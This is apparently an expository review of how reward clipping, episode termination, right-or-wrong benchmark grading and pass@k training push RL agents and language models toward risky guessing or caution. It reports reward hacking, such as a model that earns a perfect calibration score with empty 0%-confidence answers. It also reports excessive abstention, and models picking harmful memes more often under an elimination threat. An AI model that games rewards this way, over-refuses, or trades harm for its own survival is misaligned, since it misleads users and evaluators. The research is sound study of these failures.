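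If the agent's planning horizon is shorter than the period the principal cares about, the agent will take risks that look foolish over that longer period. In the assistant example, an agent with a small budget stops choosing the extreme answer once its horizon passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. It then chooses the vague answer, so it is too cautious instead of too risky until its budget has grown.

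### Clipping rewards to a fixed range

Two ordinary training practices can create a floor without an explicit budget. One is reward clipping, which became common with video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative one with −1 so that it could use the same learning settings for seven games whose scores differed greatly in size. The paper warned that this could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips its training rewards this way but reports the real game scores.

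Suppose an action earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 100 the other time. Its average reward is −9.1, but clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 raises the average to 0.8, so training favours the action over doing nothing. The upper limit discourages risk instead. A 10% chance of earning 100 is worth 10 on average but only 0.1 after clipping, so training favours a certain reward of 1. Clipping is therefore convex at the bottom of the range and concave at the top, and its effect on risk-taking depends on where the results fall. Clipping also applies to each reward separately, so a hundred losses of 1 still add up to a loss of 100.

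The best measurements come from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* by van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), who trained agents on 57 Atari games with and without clipping. Without clipping, they kept learning stable by continually rescaling the network's prediction targets, which preserved the differences between rewards. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both count as 1 after clipping. The clipped agent treated them alike, while the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

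Removing clipping didn't always help. In *Time Pilot*, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly and move on to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short planning horizons, since both agents valued only rewards in the next dozen or so seconds. Across all 57 games, the unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%. The researchers mostly describe how clipping gains affected the agents' behaviour. They did not separately measure how often clipping losses made an agent accept a large loss.

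Some designers set a minimum for a total instead of for a single reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to make a simulated skeleton walk, in which one entry capped the sum of its added penalties at −9. Once the skeleton's posture was bad enough to reach the cap, worse posture added no further penalty. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, a settings page for robot-training software, lists an option to use only positive rewards, which is on by default. If the software replaces a negative total with zero, further penalties have no effect in a step where the robot's penalties already cancel its reward.

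### Ending an episode at failure

The other practice is to stop a training run, or episode, when the agent fails. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the simulation resets when a legged robot crashes, meaning that its base touches something. This avoids wasting computing time on a robot lying on the ground, but it also means the agent gets no data about what would have happened after the fall. Unless the designers add a penalty, the agent loses the same future rewards whether the fall scratches the robot or destroys it.

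Whether this favours risk depends on the sign of those rewards. If each step earns a reward of 1, an agent that fails with 100 steps left forgoes 100, so it has good reason to be careful. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) uses this effect, combining positive rewards with early termination so that the agent tries to stay upright for longer. If each step instead carries a penalty of 1, the same failure avoids a total penalty of 100. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that the usual value of zero after termination then makes failure look too good, so the agent repeats it.

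*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. In every environment, agents given positive rewards failed to learn the task and kept going until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could also end in other ways, the agents ended episodes sooner but succeeded less often.

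Designers can penalize the failure itself, and in ordinary training a larger penalty lowers the floor on the agent's reward. The penalty has to be large enough, and clipping must not shrink it back to −1. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated how often a car could crash before published reward functions would give it a higher score for staying parked. Even under the most cautious of them, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old US drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Since a large penalty can interfere with early learning, the paper suggests starting with a small one and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

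When rewards are positive, an agent has less to lose from failure as the episode nears its end. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which a car must travel nine places along a queue to an exit. Waiting moves it forward with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward with 80% probability but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so an agent that collides loses only its chance of arriving.

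Suppose the car is one place from the exit and otherwise stays where it is. With one step left, overtaking gives it an 80% chance of arriving and waiting gives it 50%. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking gives it 90%, while overtaking straight away gives it 88%. The best policy is therefore to wait while there is time and overtake at the last moment. Agents that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust their risk-taking in this way, and those that couldn't settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

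Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. An agent that knew the time limit learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, since the fall would come after the last reward. If the real task has no deadline, they recommend adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed the time limit. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The correction applies only to artificial deadlines, so when the robot actually falls, the method still counts all later rewards as zero.

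### Language models near ruin or a deadline

There is little direct evidence on language models. In the closest test, reported in an appendix, Jarne Ornia and colleagues described the coin game in words to five models, with a budget of $1. When the prompt announced three rounds and allowed plenty of thinking, all three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the risky coin first. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the averages of 6.5 and 6.875. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the safe coin. The reasoning models also chose it when the prompt asked for a quick, intuitive answer. With ten rounds, all five models chose the safe coin.

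The three-round answers show that these models can find and use a loss floor. The ten-round answers are harder to interpret because the safe coin also has the better average on a single flip, so a model could choose it without taking survival into account. Gemini's ten-round calculation left out the cap on losses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and make no statistical claim for it.

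Poker provides more data but tests the theory less directly. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em and reduced one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that most models become more cautious when short of chips, and that there is no general tendency to take desperate risks. This fits the theory's prediction for a small budget and a long horizon. But the prompt didn't tell the models how many hands remained, so the experiment can't show what they would do with a small budget and little time.

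A threat of elimination seems to push the other way. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), models chose memes to post in a simulated market, where posts earned karma points. A harmful meme could earn slightly more than a funny one, but moderators removed it 30% of the time and charged a penalty. The best harmful meme was therefore riskier than the best funny one, and it earned about half as much on average (2,854 points compared with 5,425).

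Sakib and colleagues varied the instructions for three models over 1,089 decisions to find out what drove these choices. Asking for as much karma as possible, threatening the models or raising the target had no clear effect. Adding a rule that eliminated any model below the target raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. The 95% interval for the increase was 1.0 to 17.3 percentage points.

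That result is only partly about risk. The models had no information about how the simulation set the payoffs, and harmful memes differ from funny ones in more than variance. When the same models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes 9 points more often on average, so having their own survival at stake can't fully explain the result.

Other tests of models under threat measure different behavior. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) looked for misconduct by a financial agent that would be dismissed if its company kept losing money. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents sent to fetch treasure hesitated at the edge of a lethal zone, and the danger made them less likely to complete the task. This response is closer to the caution the theory predicts for agents with a future to protect.

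*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measure of a preference for variance. Six mostly small models chose between stopping and three gambles that lost money on average. The safest and riskiest gambles had the same expected loss but different variances. Asking the models to set their own profit goals raised the share of riskiest choices from 26–32% to 38–42% and nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate.

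In a separate slot-machine game with a starting balance of $100, Lee and colleagues found that bankruptcy depended heavily on whether a model could change its bet after a loss. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its bet once and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Limited liability doesn't explain this gambling, because the models bet money they already had and bore every loss in full. They would have maximised their expected balance by stopping at once.

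## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Test scoring can also create a loss floor. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing still has the higher average score when the chance of being right is only 1%.

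The same guess may leave the user much worse off. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, "I don't know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −3. The guess is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 to her on average. The grader gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for outcomes she values at −3, 0 and 1, so the reward is flat when her value is below zero and rises when it is above, like the payoff of an owner with limited liability. The guess is an excessive risk, but it would earn the model the same 0.3 on average even if a wrong answer were worth −300 to the user.

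### How benchmarks grade

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why language models still confidently state plausible falsehoods. They first prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even when the text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

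Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this only partly works because developers judge their models by tests that favour guessing. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. Abstaining always earns 0, and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, whatever the model's beliefs. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

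"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks used on influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below an answer with factual errors. Language models used as graders also accept some wrong answers, which increases the incentive to bluff.

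*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from using a method that reduces errors. Four models answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The researchers then added a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, both per 100 questions.

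| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when the scoring penalized errors. A developer who cares about accuracy rankings therefore has a reason to leave the check out. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has done so, and this step in the argument is the least well tested.

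### Stating a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 paper has the correct figure.)

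| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess at 30% | Value of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −1 |

An equivalent rule deducts nothing for errors and gives t points for abstaining. At t = 0.75, the model would give up a certain 0.75 points to make a guess with an expected score of 0.3. The penalty depends on the gap between the scores for an error and an abstention, so the score for an error need not be negative.

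Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did, and some tests of AI hallucination do too. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and to add it to the benchmarks that developers already use. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under a harsh one and a bold model under a mild one, so the choice of penalty determines which model scores higher. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adapt to each one.

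On SimpleQA with no stated rule, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. Its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the instructions asked for a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, so it had ranked lower because it abstained, not because it knew less.

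Stating a penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will answer accordingly. The four larger models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Smaller models respond even less to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold, the threshold had almost no effect on whether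 they abstained.

Wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find a suitable prompt. So a poor score under a stated penalty can mean that a model is overconfident, or that it hasn't learned to use the instruction.

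Critics can also object that any particular threshold is arbitrary, and Kalai and colleagues largely accept this. Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it causes, but that harm depends on the question and the user, and they consider it impractical to measure. They argue that a stated threshold is still a fair test even if someone picks it at random. This answers developers who complain about the scoring, but it is less help to users. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly may still guess too much when nobody mentions one. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation.

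### Rankings when errors cost points

The best-known benchmark that penalises errors is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, so the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in the original paper, at 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2025) announced the benchmark, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the three most accurate models, but Anthropic's Claude models led on the index because they hallucinated less.

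Later results show that the size of the penalty can change which model ranks higher. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. The hallucination rate must be a share of the questions a model did not get right, since 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%. On that reading, Gemini answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and Claude about 33%. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Gemini scores about 14 points and Claude about 10. With a penalty of 3, Claude leads with about −56 to Gemini's −67. The order changes at a penalty of about 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%, and the benchmark gives users no basis for choosing a threshold above or below that.

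A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. On a 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It probably declines most of what it can't answer, which is honest but doesn't make it a good source of facts. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is a better summary because a model that never answers gets zero.

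Artificial Analysis still publishes a separate accuracy ranking. Kalai and colleagues point out that people often use accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend that, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that guessing will still matter as models learn more, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%.

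### Training with abstention as a third outcome

Binary grading has a more direct effect when it is the training reward. A common method samples several responses to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If it contains a right answer, the abstentions fall below the average and become less likely. Abstention is therefore never reinforced. In the *TruthRL* (2025) experiments, a binary reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing.

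*TruthRL* instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An abstention now scores higher than a wrong answer in the same group but still lower than a right one. The trained model continued to abstain on some questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) lets the penalty λ for a wrong answer vary. The model should then abstain when its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), which is Kalai and colleagues' rule written in terms of the penalty. The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which implies a threshold of about 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

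But a model can learn to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. When a model still gets many questions wrong, the groups of responses that most affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions, and all of these groups push the model toward abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all have the same score and learning stops, even if the model could have learned to answer.

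*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstention even more credit: a right answer or an admission of uncertainty earns 1, and an error earns 0. Under this reward alone, a model could get the maximum score by abstaining on everything. The training therefore also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a moderate penalty, the model kept its original accuracy and mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. This result depends as much on the penalty as on the reward.

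Another approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning with threshold-based rewards gave no consistent gains, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence that the method can't work. The separate selector did better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. On the TriviaQA question set, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, it also beat the filter but scored below a system that never answers.

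### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also let the model answer every question and grade how sure it says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The first term is the usual binary reward, and the second is the quadratic score, a proper scoring rule, written as a penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model reports 30% confidence and −0.4 if it reports 100%.

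The reward needs this second property because a model could otherwise get a perfect confidence score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the quadratic score, this earns 0, less than the expected 0.09 for an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right. Under the logarithmic score, it also earns 0, but the same honest guess has an expected reward of −0.31. Under this score, the deliberate error has a higher expected reward than any honest guess with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

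Damani and colleagues prove the general condition. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and S(q, c) the penalty for the stated confidence. The model always prefers the likelier answer if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the quadratic score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. Even a bounded score needs a large enough reward for correctness. If a right answer earned only half a point, the quadratic score would also favour a deliberate error over any guess with less than a 50% chance of being right.

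Training on R is equivalent to training on all the confidence thresholds at once. Suppose each user accepts an answer only if q exceeds her own threshold t, and scores 1 for accepting a right answer, 0 for accepting a wrong one and t for rejecting either. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average score is (1 + R)/2. The equivalence is a special case of a known result, which Moon mentions, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. Training on R avoids picking a single threshold, although weighting them all equally is also a choice.

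Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
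|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness plus quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Quadratic score alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

Adding the quadratic score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. For models trained on mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7% and calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The comparison with abstention rewards is less fair, because a model trained to abstain never learns to state a confidence, and the researchers told it not to abstain during this test.

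In the last row, the model got no reward for correctness and achieved perfect calibration by giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. The logarithmic version didn't do this on HotpotQA. But in a simpler task designed to keep the model unsure, where it had to guess the next draw from five options, the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the quadratic version got 34.4% right.

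The improvement also varies between models. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. An error of about 0.2 on unfamiliar questions is still large for anyone who wants to rely on the stated confidence. And since the model still answers every question, users are protected only if they read its confidence. Kalai and colleagues think that in many applications it may be better to withhold doubtful answers, especially from people who ignore such warnings.

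## Training a model on the best of several attempts

A model that writes code can try the same task many times, and a test program can then pick an attempt that works. Only the best attempt counts, so a failed attempt doesn't lower the score as long as another one succeeds. Researchers score such sets of attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right, or, when rewards are graded, with max@k, the expected value of the best reward among k attempts. When k is 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy and max@k is the average reward.

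Scoring a set of k attempts by its best reward favours risk. If one attempt earns reward r and the best of the other k − 1 earns M, the set's score is max(r, M). This payoff is convex in r, like that of a call option with strike price M, so a mean-preserving spread in the attempt's reward never lowers the expected score. M tends to rise with k, because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few, so a larger k favours rarer and better results.

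### A sure result against a long shot

Suppose one policy always earns 0.6, and another earns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The second policy's max@k is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Attempts (k) | Always 0.6 | 1 with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.672 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.832 |

The long shot earns a third as much on average, but its expected best reward is higher when there are five or more attempts. A policy that mixes the two options can beat both with fewer attempts. With four, taking the long shot 60% of the time gives an expected best reward of 0.728, though a single attempt from this policy averages only 0.36.

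Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give an example in which a policy aims at a point near an edge at 1 and lands around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the landing point up to 1, and zero beyond. With one attempt, the best aim is about 0.86, and about 8% of attempts overshoot. When only the best of eight attempts counts, the best aim is about 0.97, and nearly 40% of attempts overshoot.

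### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour coverage

If an answer is simply right or wrong and the model's success rate on a problem is p, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so on any single problem the policy with the higher accuracy also has the higher pass@k. The two measures can rank two policies differently only because of how the policies spread their successes across problems.

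Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is concave in p, the success rate of a single attempt. At k = 4, raising p on a problem from zero to 10% adds 0.344 to pass@k, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.0015. Pass@k therefore favours coverage, meaning some chance of success on every problem.

| Success rates on the two problems | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
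| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.672 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9375 |

The first and last rows show the extremes for an average accuracy of 50%. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) derive the upper limit from Jensen's inequality.

Suppose a model can't tell which of two methods a problem needs. If it always uses the same method, it solves half the problems every time and the other half never, so extra attempts don't help. If it picks a method at random for each attempt, it has a 50% chance on every problem, and its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 0.9375. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is the same either way. This randomness is closer to diversification than to gambling, because it makes all four attempts less likely to fail together.

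Evaluators usually estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, counting the c right ones, and calculating what share of all possible sets of k contain a right answer:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 right answers in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@4 is 0.667. Putting the observed 20% into the formula for pass@k gives only 0.590. That shortcut is too low on average because the formula is concave.

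### Reweighting the training step

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises p on each problem. The slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so training on pass@k is the same as ordinary training with each problem's update multiplied by that slope. When k is 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

The simplest way to train on the best of k is to draw k responses and give all of them the best reward in the group. If k is 4 and only one answer is right, training reinforces the three wrong ones too. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this hitchhiking in *RSPO*. The errors cancel over many groups, because right answers appear more often in groups with a high reward, but learning is slow.

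Risk-seeking policy optimization (RSPO) reinforces only the right answers. It draws n responses to a problem and gives each right answer a weight of k times the estimated chance that k − 1 other responses would all be wrong. With 16 responses and k = 4, each right answer gets a weight of 3.2 when two are right and 0.49 when eight are right. If 14 or more are right, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

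For graded rewards, the weight is

k · E[max(0, r − M)],

where M is again the best of k − 1 other attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the response's marginal contribution to the best reward. In the earlier example, suppose the other attempts have already earned 0.6. Another safe attempt contributes nothing, while a long shot contributes 0.4 with a 20% chance, or 0.08 on average. Training therefore begins to favour the long shot as soon as k is 2, even though a policy that always takes it needs five attempts to beat the safe one.

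Walder and Karkhanis calculate the weights differently. They form every possible subset of size k from the n responses to a problem. For each response, they take the subsets that contain it and average how much each subset's best reward would fall without it. For right-or-wrong answers, this gives the same weights as RSPO, apart from a constant factor. Both methods allow any k up to n, whereas an earlier method required k to equal n.

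### The exponential objective

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)].

This approaches the average reward as β approaches zero, and the highest reward the policy can produce, however rare, as β grows. A negative β favours caution. The policy that always earns 0.6 has a value of 0.6 at every β. The long shot has a value of 0.41 at β = 2, 0.62 at β = 4 and 0.80 at β = 8, and it overtakes the safe policy at about β = 3.8.

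Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, adapts a standard method called GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question. It changes only the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. The advantage becomes

(1/β) · (exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) − 1).

For right-or-wrong rewards, this again multiplies each problem's update by a number that depends on the success rate. The table compares the multipliers.

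| Success rate on the problem | Ordinary training | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Exponential, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.004 | less than 0.000001 | 0.47 |

All three alternatives shift training toward hard problems, but the exponential objective still gives easy ones about half their usual weight. Jiang and colleagues argue that this helps preserve single-attempt accuracy.

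Another experiment tested whether the objective helps a learner escape a poor starting point. A policy chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards, starting near one worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. It settled on the 0.6 action when β was below 4 and found the best action when β was 4 or more, though very large values slowed learning. Because each action's reward was certain, the policy gained from searching more widely without taking any risk in its final choice.

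### What happens to single-attempt accuracy

Ordinary training tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few solutions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, several models trained with GRPO solved fewer problems than before training when given more than 256 attempts at each. This gives researchers a practical reason to train on several attempts, but the results for a single attempt vary.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B on mathematics, coding and the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The table gives percentages on held-out problems.

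| Model and task | Pass@1, ordinary training | Pass@1, pass@8 training | Pass@16, ordinary training | Pass@16, pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

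In mathematics and coding, the models' scores fell by 1.5 to 4 points with a single attempt and rose by 5 to 11 points with sixteen. Both scores rose on the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled. Walder and Karkhanis think training on pass@8 restarted progress there by making the models explore more.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training with k = 1 tended to give the best single-attempt accuracy, while training with k = 8 tended to give the best pass@8. The hitchhiking method got worse as k rose.

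RS-GRPO did better on single attempts. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 from 45.3% under GRPO to 48.3% and its pass@1 from 26.6% to 28.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0% and pass@1 hardly changed. Two rival methods gave the larger model a higher pass@32, about 50% or 51%, but a pass@1 of about 26%. RS-GRPO seems to balance the two measures more evenly, but it didn't remove the trade-off between them. On five of the benchmarks, 8% of the problems that the larger model never solved under GRPO became occasionally solvable, and 3% moved the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, and 1% made the reverse move.

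Training on pass@k can lower accuracy, even though raising pass@k on any one problem also raises accuracy on that problem. Barakat and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same parameters for every problem. A change that helps with a hard problem can hurt performance on easy ones, and pass@k training gives the hard problem much more weight. They measured this in two models, using only problems that the models found very easy or very hard. The average update would have improved accuracy with equal weights but reduced it with pass@k weights, even for a model with 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones.

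They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five separate runs. Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points, from 83.8% to 85.5%, and pass@1 fell by 2.40 points, from 70.1% to 67.7%. The experiment had no matching run with ordinary training, so it shows how far pass@1 fell from the starting model, but not how much lower it ended up than it would have with ordinary training.

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) reports that filling a small training budget with problems the model failed lowers pass@1 if researchers ignore whether the model could solve them with more attempts.

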